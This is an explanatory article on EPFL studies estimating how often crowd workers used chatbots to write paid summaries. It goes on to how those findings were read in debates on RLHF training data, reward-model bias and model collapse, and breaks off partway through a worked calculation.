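# How EPFL's findings on crowd workers and chatbots were received in debates on human feedback and data

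## What did the EPFL studies find about crowd workers and chatbots?

Crowd work consists of small tasks that many people do online, such as labelling a photograph, summarizing a paragraph or filling in a survey, usually for between a few cents and a few dollars. AI developers use it to produce training data, and social scientists use it to find participants for experiments. Both are usually paying for a human answer. In June 2023, three computer scientists at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, estimated that workers had used a language model (an AI system that produces text in reply to a prompt, such as the one behind ChatGPT) for 33–46% of the summaries in a small test. A larger study on a different platform put the share at about a third. People soon cited these figures in arguments about how companies train AI, what happens to models that learn from other models'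 text, and whether online experiments still study people. How well the figures support those arguments depends on what the researchers measured.

The first study took place on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon opened in 2005 and later scheduled for closure on 30 September 2026. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, the idea arose because Amazon's site had tens of thousands of duplicate product listings that its engineers could not write software to find. A manager named Venky Harinarayan devised a way to split the job into small pieces and send them to people at their own computers. The service is named after the Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. In the service's early days, Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon described in ACM Queue how it worked. A "requester" posts a task at a price of one cent or more and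 deposits the money in advance. Workers choose tasks, send back answers, and are paid when the requester approves their work. The requester's software handles the exchange like an ordinary call to another computer.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called crowd work "artificial artificial intelligence" because people do the work that a machine seems to be doing. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) added a third "artificial" in the title of their paper, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, because those people may themselves be using a chatbot.

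Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk to AI developers as a cheap way to collect and label training data and to get human feedback for checking and retraining a model. Academics discovered it a few years after the launch. *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a paper on Mechanical Turk participants, lists its attractions as a claimed pool of up to 500,000 workers who are more varied than the students at any one university, low rates of pay, and very fast data collection. *Too Good to Be True*, an article on bad data from the platform, quotes an estimate that up to 45% of the articles in top behavioural and social science journals in 2015 included at least one Mechanical Turk study. The EPFL group's second study used Prolific, which recruits participants mainly for research but also sells to AI developers, and counts more than 200,000 active participants.

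Workers on such platforms are paid by the task, so they earn more if they work faster. IEEE Spectrum cites research from 2017 that put the median wage on Mechanical Turk at about $2 an hour. At that wage, a tool that writes a passable paragraph in seconds is obviously appealing.

### The Mechanical Turk study

The researchers reused a task from a 2019 study by Ribeiro, West and a colleague, Kristina Gligoric. That study paid workers to shorten abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and then to shorten each other's versions, to see how information is lost as a message passes from person to person. It used 16 abstracts, on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. For the new study, Veselovsky and colleagues kept only one step, paying workers $1 to read an abstract of about 2,000 characters and write a summary of at least 100 words. They estimated four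 minutes per summary, or $15 an hour. The task suited them because it is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot. Machine-written summaries would also have ruined the original research, which studied how humans summarize.

Around 1 June 2023 they collected 48 summaries from 44 workers, and 46 remained once they had removed duplicates.

It was hard to tell which of the 46 summaries came from a chatbot, because off-the-shelf detectors did poorly on this material. The commercial tool GPTZero identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained a detector for this task, starting from a small existing language model called e5-base. They used 128 good summaries from the 2019 experiment and the 16 original abstracts as examples of human writing, and 320 ChatGPT summaries, 20 for each abstract, as examples of machine writing. They prompted ChatGPT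 with the workers' own instructions because they suspected that many workers had done the same, since keystroke logs showed workers copying those instructions. The detector was right 99% of the time on texts held back from training, and 97% of the time when those texts concerned abstracts that were not in the training data.

Those scores are high, but the test was easy because the detector only had to distinguish text people wrote in 2019 from unedited ChatGPT output. A worker in 2023 might have reworded the chatbot's draft, used a different chatbot, or mixed its sentences with their own. The researchers had no labelled sample of such texts to test the detector on.

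The range of 33–46% comes from applying two thresholds to the detector's scores. The detector gives each text a score, the logit, which corresponds to a probability *p* that the text is machine-made: logit = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). At a threshold of 0, a probability of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) counted as synthetic. At a threshold of 4, a probability of about 98%, 15 did (33%).

The "33–46%" figure is one measurement read at two thresholds, though readers can easily mistake it for a confidence interval. The actual confidence intervals, which account for chance variation in so small a sample, are far wider, at 31% to 61% for the looser threshold and 20% to 45% for the stricter one. They don't account for any mistakes the detector made on unfamiliar kinds of text. The figure is strictly a share of submissions, although the paper's abstract applies it to workers. This makes little difference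 because almost everybody submitted only one summary.

As a check, the researchers logged keystrokes and pasting on the task page. Workers pasted at least some text into 41 of the 46 summaries. They typed the other five in full, and the detector, at the strict threshold, classed all five as human. Veselovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector rarely mistakes human writing for machine writing.

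This is weak evidence because the check used only five texts. A detector that wrongly flagged a third of all human summaries would still get all five right about one time in eight. The check also depends on typed summaries being written by humans, but a worker could have typed out a chatbot's answer from another window.

Pasting alone doesn't prove that a worker used a chatbot either, since many workers pasted in phrases or passages from the abstract they were summarizing. The researchers therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. Thirteen of the pasted summaries had an overlap below 10%, and the detector had classed ten of those as synthetic. That result would be expected if the workers were pasting from a chatbot, but it would also fit someone who drafted a summary in a word processor and pasted it across. The logs therefore support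 the detector's classifications but can't confirm each one.

Veselovsky and colleagues said that they had studied only one task and did not know how far the result would apply to others, especially tasks that are hard for models. But they also wrote in the same paper that crowdsourced text is "already produced to a large extent by machines", which 46 medical summaries cannot establish.

### The Prolific study

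Within weeks, the EPFL group ran a bigger test, joined by two researchers from Prolific and one from Microsoft. On 3 July 2023 they gave the same task to workers on Prolific, and on 23 July they ran an experiment on ways to stop workers using chatbots. They released a preprint that October, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the same title in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in March 2025, but it describes what workers did in the summer of 2023.

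The July 3 sample had 161 workers in the published version (the preprint has 168, with identical estimates). Nobody told them anything about chatbots. Veselovsky and colleagues used a new detector, trained on more material, including summaries by the stronger model GPT-4, and converted its scores into a share of workers in three ways. Counting every summary that scored above 50% gave 33.3%. Averaging the probabilities, after adjusting them to better match the detector's real accuracy, gave 35.2%.

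The last method corrects the simple count for known error rates. If the detector flags a share *a* of human texts by mistake and misses a share *b* of machine texts, then

observed share = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true share,

and one can solve for the true share, which came to 35.4%. The three confidence intervals together run from about 26% to 43%, much tighter than on Mechanical Turk. GPTZero, the commercial detector, flagged 28.5% of the same summaries.

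The keystroke logs were more informative this time because only 53% of workers pasted anything, against 89% on Mechanical Turk. The detector flagged 55% of the summaries with pasted text and 9% of those without. If all the summaries without pasted text were written by humans, and the detector wrongly flagged human-written pasted ones just as often, the true share of chatbot-written summaries would be roughly 27% rather than 33%. The headline figure could therefore be several points too high, but false alarms at that rate would not account for most of it.

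For the experiment, the researchers split 720 workers at random into nine groups by crossing two kinds of deterrent. One was a request. Some workers received none, some were asked indirectly to summarize "in your own words", and some read a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning about monitoring. The other was a hurdle: the abstract appeared as ordinary text, or as an image that workers could not copy, or on a page with copying and pasting switched off. The preprint gives the estimated share of workers using a model in each group:

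| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with the image lowered the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%, and disabling pasting also lowered it. The polite, indirect request had no statistically significant effect. With about 80 workers in each group, the estimates for individual cells are rough. The top-left cell repeated the conditions of 3 July and came out at 27.6%, compared with 35.2% in the earlier sample, using the same method of averaging probabilities. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but "a bit over a quarter" would be as fair a description as "about a third".

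After the task, the workers answered a short survey that asked whether they had used AI. The researchers promised that the answer would not affect their pay or their account, but few said they had used it. To check the replies, the researchers looked for two signs that were strong evidence of AI use. ChatGPT's web page added four blank lines to text copied in a certain way, and some workers had finished faster than anyone could plausibly read and type. These signs identified 31 workers, of whom 11 admitted to using a model. Another 31 people said they had used one although neither the signs nor the detector had flagged them, so the detector also misses some cases.

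Directly asking workers not to use chatbots, without adding a hurdle, cut the share who admitted using them from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the detector's estimate of actual use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. A researcher who forbids chatbots and then asks about them will hear mostly denials. Veselovsky and colleagues warn of a similar problem with the hurdles, because blocking pasting means it can no longer serve as a clue to chatbot use.

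### Better summaries, but more alike

By one measure, the summaries that the detector classed as synthetic were better than the human ones. In each abstract, the researchers had marked the key terms describing who took part in the medical study, what was done to them and what the results were. Synthetic summaries kept 40.1% of these terms, compared with 31.2% for human ones. In the 2019 experiment, this measure had closely tracked people's ratings of quality. The gap persisted when the researchers sorted the summaries by the workers' admissions, or by the blank lines and impossible speeds, instead of the detector's verdicts. Telling workers not to use AI lowered the retention of key terms by 5.8%. The researchers guess that these workers also became reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract, which helps preserve its key terms.

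The synthetic summaries were also much more similar to one another than the human ones were. Veselovsky and colleagues compared pairs of summaries of the same abstract, scored each pair by the longest sequence of words that appeared in both in the same order, and averaged the results. The homogeneity score was 45.6% for synthetic summaries and 27.1% for human ones.

This loss of variety hardly matters to a company that wants sixteen accurate summaries, but it matters a good deal to someone studying how people differ, because the unusual answers disappear first. Some of the gap in variety may come from how the summaries were sorted. A detector that recognizes patterns typical of ChatGPT will group together texts that share them, and it may classify a chatbot draft that a worker has thoroughly rewritten as human. The deterrents cut estimated chatbot use by up to almost half, but they did not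 make the summaries as a whole significantly more varied.

### The authors' own cautions

Both studies used a task that the researchers picked because chatbots do it easily. Veselovsky and colleagues argue that workers will use chatbots for other kinds of crowd work too, or already do, since models keep improving and workers have a strong incentive to use them. That forecast is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it. Neither study included a multiple-choice survey, an image-labelling job or a comparison of two chatbot answers.

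They also expected their estimates to become outdated quickly, noting their "low temporal validity." The hurdles became outdated first. In September 2023, two months after the experiment, ChatGPT became able to read images, and other tools soon let users call up a model by selecting text, without pasting it.

The published paper cautions against equating the use of a language model with cheating. The workers on Mechanical Turk and in the first Prolific sample had received no instructions on the subject, so they had broken none, and for some jobs a worker with a chatbot may be what the buyer needs. The authors question whether spellchecked text should count as synthetic, and expect the line between human and synthetic text to blur further as these tools become part of ordinary writing. They advise researchers to ask whether their data must represent human behaviour, preferences or opinions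 and, if so, whether the variety among people matters. They expect chatbots to do the most harm when both answers are yes.

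## Did the findings show that human feedback for training AI is unreliable?

In June 2023, soon after the first EPFL paper came out, reporters turned a result about summaries into a claim about how companies train AI. MIT Technology Review, in an article quoted at length in Slashdot's *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI*, warned that a significant proportion of people paid to train models "may be themselves outsourcing that work to AI". In Futurism's *People Are Using AI to Automate Responses to Site That Pays Them*, Harrison Dupré wrote that this could be happening "in some instances", but the picture caption described "droves" of workers doing it. Parmy Olson, in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished, wrote that some of the people behind the scenes "are training new AI with old AI". TechCrunch's article, which a blogger reposted as *we should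 all be worried about ai* (2023), argued that this matters because anyone who still pays for Mechanical Turk when AI is so cheap is counting on people being better at something.

The workers in the study summarized medical abstracts. They were not training a model, and none of them rated a chatbot's answer or chose between two answers.

Reporters linked the study's summaries to AI training through Mechanical Turk. Companies buy training data on the platform, and workers there use chatbots, so some training data presumably comes from chatbots. That inference is fair, but it doesn't establish how much, because the 33–46% estimate applies only to the summaries. Platformer's *The AI is eating itself* noted the small sample but wrongly reported that workers "increasingly admit" to using language models. The researchers had not asked workers about their use and had measured it only once. The Decoder's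 *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources* followed the paper more closely and described the figure as a share of the summaries in the study.

West and his co-authors had encouraged a broad reading of their result by calling it a "canary in the coal mine", but they did not expect "the end of crowd work". They thought workers might stop producing material from scratch and become a "human filter", detecting where models succeed and where they fail. Human feedback already involves similar work. It is only worth paying for if the workers do the judging themselves, and the study did not test whether they do.

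### Where a chatbot could enter the training

Human feedback means the example answers, comparisons and ratings that people supply to train a model. Developers mostly use it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer.

The process often begins with people writing examples of how a good assistant would reply to a prompt. The developer then trains the model to imitate these examples. According to a report excerpted on beSpacific, ChatGPT is fluent because companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write such examples and grade the model's responses. Writing examples is the step that most resembles the EPFL task, because a worker can paste the instructions into a chatbot and hand in the result. The new model would then learn to imitate an older one, including the sameness the EPFL group found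 in chatbot summaries. The Decoder also points to a legal risk, because OpenAI forbids using its models' output to train competing products, and a developer could break that rule without knowing it.

In the next step, the model produces two replies to the same prompt and a worker picks the better one. Workers are probably less tempted to use a chatbot for this than for a writing task such as summarizing, unless the replies are long and technical or the buyer also wants written reasons. Using a chatbot would mean copying both replies across, asking for a verdict and coming back to click, while someone who only wants to finish quickly can click without reading. The EPFL group's method would not work on these choices, because a click leaves no text for a detector to examine.

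The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that scores answers to predict which one people would prefer. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Crowd workers take no part in these two steps, but any comparisons judged by a chatbot affect the scores and, through them, the finished model.

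### What delegated comparisons would do

An invented example gives an idea of the effect. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, while a chatbot would pick A 90% of the time. If workers hand 35% of the comparisons to the chatbot, the share of judgements in favour of A becomes

0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 90% = 70.5%.

A standard reward model turns that share into a gap between two scores. If *p* is the share of judgements for A, and *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores, then

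*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This is the log-odds, which the EPFL group also used for its detector's scores. Unaided people would produce a gap of 0.41. With 35% of comparisons delegated, the gap more than doubles. The table shows some other cases.

| Who answers in the worker's place | Share of comparisons | Judgements for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 60.0% | 0.41 |
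| Chatbot that picks A 90% of the time | 1% | 60.3% | 0.42 |
| Chatbot that picks A 90% of the time | 35% | 70.5% | 0.87 |
| Chatbot that picks A 10% of the time | 35% | 42.5% | −0.30 |
| Random clicking | 35% | 56.5% | 0.26 |

The harm depends on both how often workers use the chatbot and how far its preferences differ from people's. A chatbot with exactly the same preferences as people would not change the result, however many workers consulted it. One that strongly preferred B, the less popular answer, would reverse the result once workers delegated more than 20% of the comparisons, and the reward model would learn that B is better. Random clicking would only shrink the gap between the answers towards zero, without reversing the result.

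Collecting more comparisons does not help, because it narrows the uncertainty around 70.5% when people's real preference is 60%. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual model of feedback as *y* = *f*(*H*, *x*, *ε*), where a judgement *y* depends on a person *H*, an example *x* and random noise *ε*. Random noise tends to average out over many judgements, but a chatbot's preferences do not, because everyone who consults the same chatbot biases the data in the same direction.

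Keeping the workers whose answers best match everyone else's is a common quality check, but it could make matters worse because it would tend to keep the chatbot users. In the example, two unaided people agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while two workers who each ask the chatbot agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Comparing workers with a trusted reference is safer. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI selected evaluators for agreement with its own researchers' judgements. This test can expose a chatbot user wherever the researchers and the chatbot disagree.

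The last step of training can magnify the tilt. This step commonly penalizes the model for moving away from its original answers, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the penalty has strength *β*, full optimization multiplies the model's original odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap/*β*). With *β* at 0.5, a model that was equally likely to give either answer would end up choosing A 69% of the time if it learned from people alone, and 85% of the time if 35% of comparisons were delegated.

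All these inputs are hypothetical. The 35% is taken from the Prolific estimate for summaries, and the chatbot's 90% is arbitrary. If workers delegated only 1% of the work to a chatbot, a developer would not notice the difference.

### How RLHF researchers used the result

In July 2023, Casper and colleagues published a survey of RLHF's weaknesses that cited the first EPFL paper, released a month earlier. They wrote that it was "becoming increasingly common" for knowledge workers to outsource work to chatbots, "defeating the purpose of human oversight". This goes beyond what the study showed, because a single measurement cannot show an increase and the workers were summarizing medical abstracts, not overseeing a model. The worry is still sound, since a rater who passes on a chatbot's verdict adds no human check. DeepLearning.AI, in *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*, was more careful and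 told AI practitioners only that the workers they hire "may use AI" to produce human data.

In the survey, the citation comes at the end of a paragraph on mistakes that people make for lack of time, attention or care. Casper and colleagues observe that evaluators are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. They class these mistakes as "tractable", meaning that developers could address them with better methods without giving up RLHF. That label may be a little optimistic, because supervising workers or paying them to take their time costs money. Casper and colleagues class the trade-off between cost and quality as "fundamental", a problem that RLHF cannot fully solve.

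Casper and colleagues also list as a fundamental problem that people judge difficult work badly even when they try. They cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Human feedback was therefore unreliable on hard tasks before workers could delegate it to chatbots, and a worker who used a chatbot to look for errors might do better than one who didn't.

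### Evidence from data vendors

Evidence from companies that sell training data bears more directly than either EPFL paper on the claim that people paid to train AI use AI to do it. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an investigation by the magazine Inc. into Scale AI, one of the largest of these companies. Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme in which Scale's contractors helped train Google's AI systems. According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

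The work often required advanced degrees, but former contractors said nobody checked for them. One recalled another department dumping 800 spammers into their team. So much chatbot text came in that supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, an online detector. A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything reached customers.

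In this case, people on a programme to train a named company's models handed in chatbot output. The phrase "thought processes" suggests that they used it more for written reasoning than for simple choices, as one would expect from the EPFL results. But the account gives no rate and mixes chatbot text with other junk. How much of it reached Google is also in dispute. The use of ZeroGPT is not very reassuring, given how poorly off-the-shelf detectors did on the EPFL summaries.

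OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, for the news site 404 Media, that multiple contractors had been fired for using AI to do this work, out of the many thousands who help improve the company's models. A week earlier, Cox (2026) had used leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to describe part of the work, in which people read real ChatGPT users' prompts. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts.

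The dismissals show that some contractors use chatbots and that the agencies object to it, but not how common it is. A handful of dismissals among thousands of people could mean that few contractors use chatbots, or that the audits miss most of those who do. Asking the contractors would not give a reliable answer either, since most of the clearest chatbot users in EPFL's Prolific experiment did not admit to it.

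There appears to be no public estimate of how much commercial feedback data comes from chatbots. The nearest figure concerns Prolific, where later research found ChatGPT assistance in about 1% of submissions, with choices or ratings involved in about half of those. A developer could in principle estimate the share in its own data by planting comparisons on which a chatbot and closely supervised people are known to differ. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

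delegated share = (observed share − people's share) / (chatbot's share − people's share).

In the invented example, this is (70.5 − 60) / (90 − 60), which recovers the 35%. The method requires a reliable sample of unaided people and a good guess about which chatbot the workers used, and both are hard to get.

### AI feedback on purpose

Developers now also deliberately replace human raters with models, which might make the worry seem out of date. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this reinforcement learning from AI feedback and lists successes in training language models and in control tasks without any human involvement. The EPFL group itself cited research in which ChatGPT labelled text better than crowd workers did. If a model's judgements are good enough to train on, a worker who submits them without saying so may do no harm.

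That is probably true for some labels. Whether a product review mentions the price has a right answer, and a chatbot may find it more often than a tired worker. The claim is less convincing when the buyer wants to know what people like. A developer who uses AI feedback on purpose chooses the model, writes the criteria it applies, and knows which labels came from it, so the developer can compare those labels with human ones or throw them out. When a worker uses a chatbot without saying so, the developer can do none of this. The judgement may come from an old free model with a one-line prompt, yet it is recorded as a human opinion. Veselovsky and colleagues add that the buyer could have prompted a model directly, probably for less money.

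Undisclosed chatbot use also distorts the human answers against which developers check deliberate AI feedback. In the invented example, the chatbot agrees with an unaided person 58% of the time. If 35% of the supposedly human answers come from the same chatbot, the measured agreement rises to 66%, and the AI feedback looks closer to human preferences than it is. Developers may therefore need to protect a small human sample used for checking more carefully than a large one used for training.

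Olson complained that when one black box is used to train another, the new system becomes harder to scrutinize and its biases may become more entrenched. That concern also applies when AI feedback is deliberate and disclosed, although a developer who knows where the labels came from can at least investigate.

### The closure of Mechanical Turk

The EPFL figure returned to the news in August 2026, when Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk on 30 September. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) had the subheading "Nearly half the workers were using AI" above a sentence that put the share at up to 46%. That was the upper estimate from 46 summaries, but the subheading applied it to the whole marketplace. The article also linked the study to the closure, claiming that the study had measured the gap between what is easy for people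 and what is easy for machines, and that this gap had now closed. But the researchers had deliberately picked a task that was already easy for machines, so they could not have measured the gap.

Amazon offered no such explanation. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, reproduces the company's notice, which attributes the decision only to "an assessment". Kauffman once worked on the platform full time and later became an organizer with Turkopticon, a group run by the platform's workers. She complains about low pay, mass rejections of finished work and faulty account suspensions, but does not mention workers' use of chatbots.

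Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organizer, told CNBC that Mechanical Turk had been in decline for years. She said Amazon had put fewer resources into improving it, while many workers had moved to new rivals. Chatbots could have hastened the decline, either by making buyers distrust the answers or by doing the small jobs themselves, but neither Amazon nor Pawloski gave that as the reason. The Next Web reports that the market for labelled data has grown. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific recruit people to train models, and the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks for a few cents.

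## Could AI-written crowd work lead to model collapse?

A few weeks before the Mechanical Turk study came out, Ilia Shumailov, a computer scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues posted a preprint called *The Curse of Recursion*. They had trained successive generations of models on data generated by earlier ones and found that the models lost variety and accuracy, an effect they called model collapse. Veselovsky and colleagues cited the preprint when discussing the implications of their own result. They described a "widespread concern" that chatbots would write much of what is online, which could degrade later models and magnify the values and ideologies built into them. They also worried that human data would become harder to get because crowd workers were already using chatbots. They did not claim that the summaries they had bought would make any model collapse.

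MIT Technology Review then asked Shumailov about the EPFL result, in an article that Slashdot quoted at length. He explained that a model trained on another model's mistakes can absorb and amplify them over time, making their origins harder to trace. Developers who use artificial data acquire "the errors from the misunderstandings of the models and statistical errors", he said, and he saw no simple way to stop those errors from biasing later models. He was describing what could happen if developers trained on chatbot output, and he did not estimate how much of it they used. One Slashdot commenter went further and predicted that training on web data would be possible "for another year or so". More than three years later, developers still train on web data, and Turgeman and Tirer (2026) observe in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that models have kept improving dramatically.

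### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one person in 200 would mention a certain minor side effect when summarizing a medical abstract. In a sample of 100 summaries, the chance that nobody mentions it is 0.995^100, or about 61%. If nobody does, a model that copied the proportions in that sample would never mention it, and neither would any later model that learned only from its output. A point that half of all people mention has almost no chance of being lost this way.

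Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the *Nature* version of the preprint, call the loss of rare cases "early" collapse. They point out that these cases often matter to marginalized groups. In "late" collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Finite samples are the main cause, but errors can also build up because a model is too simple to represent its data or because the training procedure fits the model badly.

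A toy model with numbers instead of text shows how fast variety can shrink. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), calculate their mean and variance, and use those two values to define a new bell curve. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. The variance, which measures spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. Numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected variance of a sample of *n* is only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance. With 100 numbers, 1% disappears in each generation:

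expected variance after *t* generations = 0.99^*t* × original variance.

After 100 generations, about 37% of the variance is left. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that even then the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. With this correction, the average over many runs stays level only because a few runs end up with a very large variance.

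Now change one condition. In each generation, 35% of the sample comes from the latest fitted curve and 65% is fresh human data from the original one. If *v* is the variance as a share of the original, and one ignores drift in the mean, then

next *v* = 0.99 × (0.35 × *v* + 0.65).

The variance settles near 98.5%, however many generations follow. Human data alone would give 99%, so the model output lowers it by only half a percentage point. Even if 90% of each sample were model output, the variance would settle at about 91%. In this toy model, collapse happens only if human data stop arriving, so a one-third share of chatbot text is far from enough to cause it.

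This is only an illustration. Language does not follow a bell curve, and the 35% is the Prolific estimate for one summarizing task. The EPFL researchers also did not train a new chatbot, so they had no second generation in which to observe collapse.

### What researchers disagree about

In their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, they found "only minor degradation". Their warning of "irreversible defects" concerned indiscriminate use of generated text.

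Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not throw away their old data whenever they train a new model. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on unseen stories rose with each generation. When they added the output to the existing data instead, the error stayed level or fell.

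They could calculate the difference exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. With replacement, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first model's error. With accumulation, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the first error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Each new batch makes up a smaller part of the growing pool, so its mistakes count for less.

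The experiments were not quite as reassuring as the formula. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories used as "real" data, so the language test showed the value of keeping an original dataset, but not of keeping human writing in particular. In a separate test with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not count this loss of variety as collapse, because they defined collapse by growing error, but it is the kind of loss that Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse.

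Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. In one of their examples, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it was better seen as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare material, and nobody knows how much. Several of them had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers do not support that view independently.

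Turgeman and Tirer studied a case closer to crowd work, in which a developer keeps adding new data without knowing which items are human. Using bell curves again, they proved that the estimates approach the truth as long as a fixed share of each new batch is human, however small. If less than half of each batch is model output, the error in the estimated mean falls at the same rate as with purely human data, although it may be larger by a constant factor. Above half, the error falls more slowly. Halving it takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is model output, and about 10^15 times as much at 99%.

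On that account, the EPFL share of about a third is safe because it is below one half. The account also implies that perfect detection of chatbot text would bring only a limited gain at that level, whereas above one half the gain would keep growing as data accumulated.

Other recent work is less comforting. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models, often used to generate images, drift away from the original data when only 10% of the data in each round is fresh. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts an earlier proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. This failure differs from the one in the toy model, because a model can stop benefiting from extra data without getting worse in every generation.

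The main papers in the dispute over model collapse do not use crowd work as evidence. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues, and Turgeman and Tirer cite neither EPFL paper, and neither EPFL paper appears in the main reference list of the *Nature* article. The EPFL group did cite research on collapse, and a journalist connected the group's findings with that research.

### Crowd work compared with the web

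Crowd work makes up very little of the text a large language model learns from. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A million 100-word summaries would be roughly 130 million tokens, or about a thousandth of one percent of that. Even if chatbots had written them all, the effect on this stage of training would probably be too small to notice.

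The web is a far larger source of generated text than crowd work. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. One in ten showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%, which happens to match the EPFL estimate for Prolific. But Pew notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample. The detector also flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably false alarms.

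The share of AI text on the web may be higher than one in ten. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They covered all languages, left out pages with very little text, and corrected for the detectors' false positives and false negatives, whereas Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged. The choice of languages cannot explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common on English pages than on others. They also found it less often on the most heavily linked sites (11.6%) than on the least linked (27.5%), so a developer who favours prominent sites would collect less of it.

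Crowd work still matters more than its volume suggests, because people buy it to get human answers. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers will need to preserve the original human data and keep finding new data that models did not write. Hiring people is one of the few ways to get such data on demand. Suppose a developer wants 65% of each new batch to be human and buys all of that share from crowd workers. If chatbots wrote 35% of what the workers handed in, the true human share would be 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. Without the developer knowing, more than half of the batch would be model output, and learning slows down at that level in Turgeman and Tirer's model.

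Data from before chatbots were common offers some protection, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies already hold large collections of it. But it can't include people's reactions to anything that has happened since.

Workers' answers can also enter training as labels instead of text. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) considers a case in which labels from earlier models could lead a statistical procedure to discard important variables before anyone fits the final model. This is a more plausible risk for crowd work than filling the web with AI-written prose, but the EPFL studies did not measure labelling.

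### Less variety without collapse

The EPFL data support a narrower concern, that a dataset with many chatbot summaries will probably be less varied than its buyer expects. The chatbot summaries were more alike than the human ones. Veselovsky and colleagues also took their detector's high accuracy as a sign that ChatGPT's summaries lacked diversity, since even a small model could learn to recognize them.

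The toy model above leaves this out, because its generated numbers start with almost the same spread as the human ones. Suppose instead that a chatbot's answers have the same average as people's but only half the variance. If it supplies 35% of a dataset, the variance falls at once to

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 82.5%

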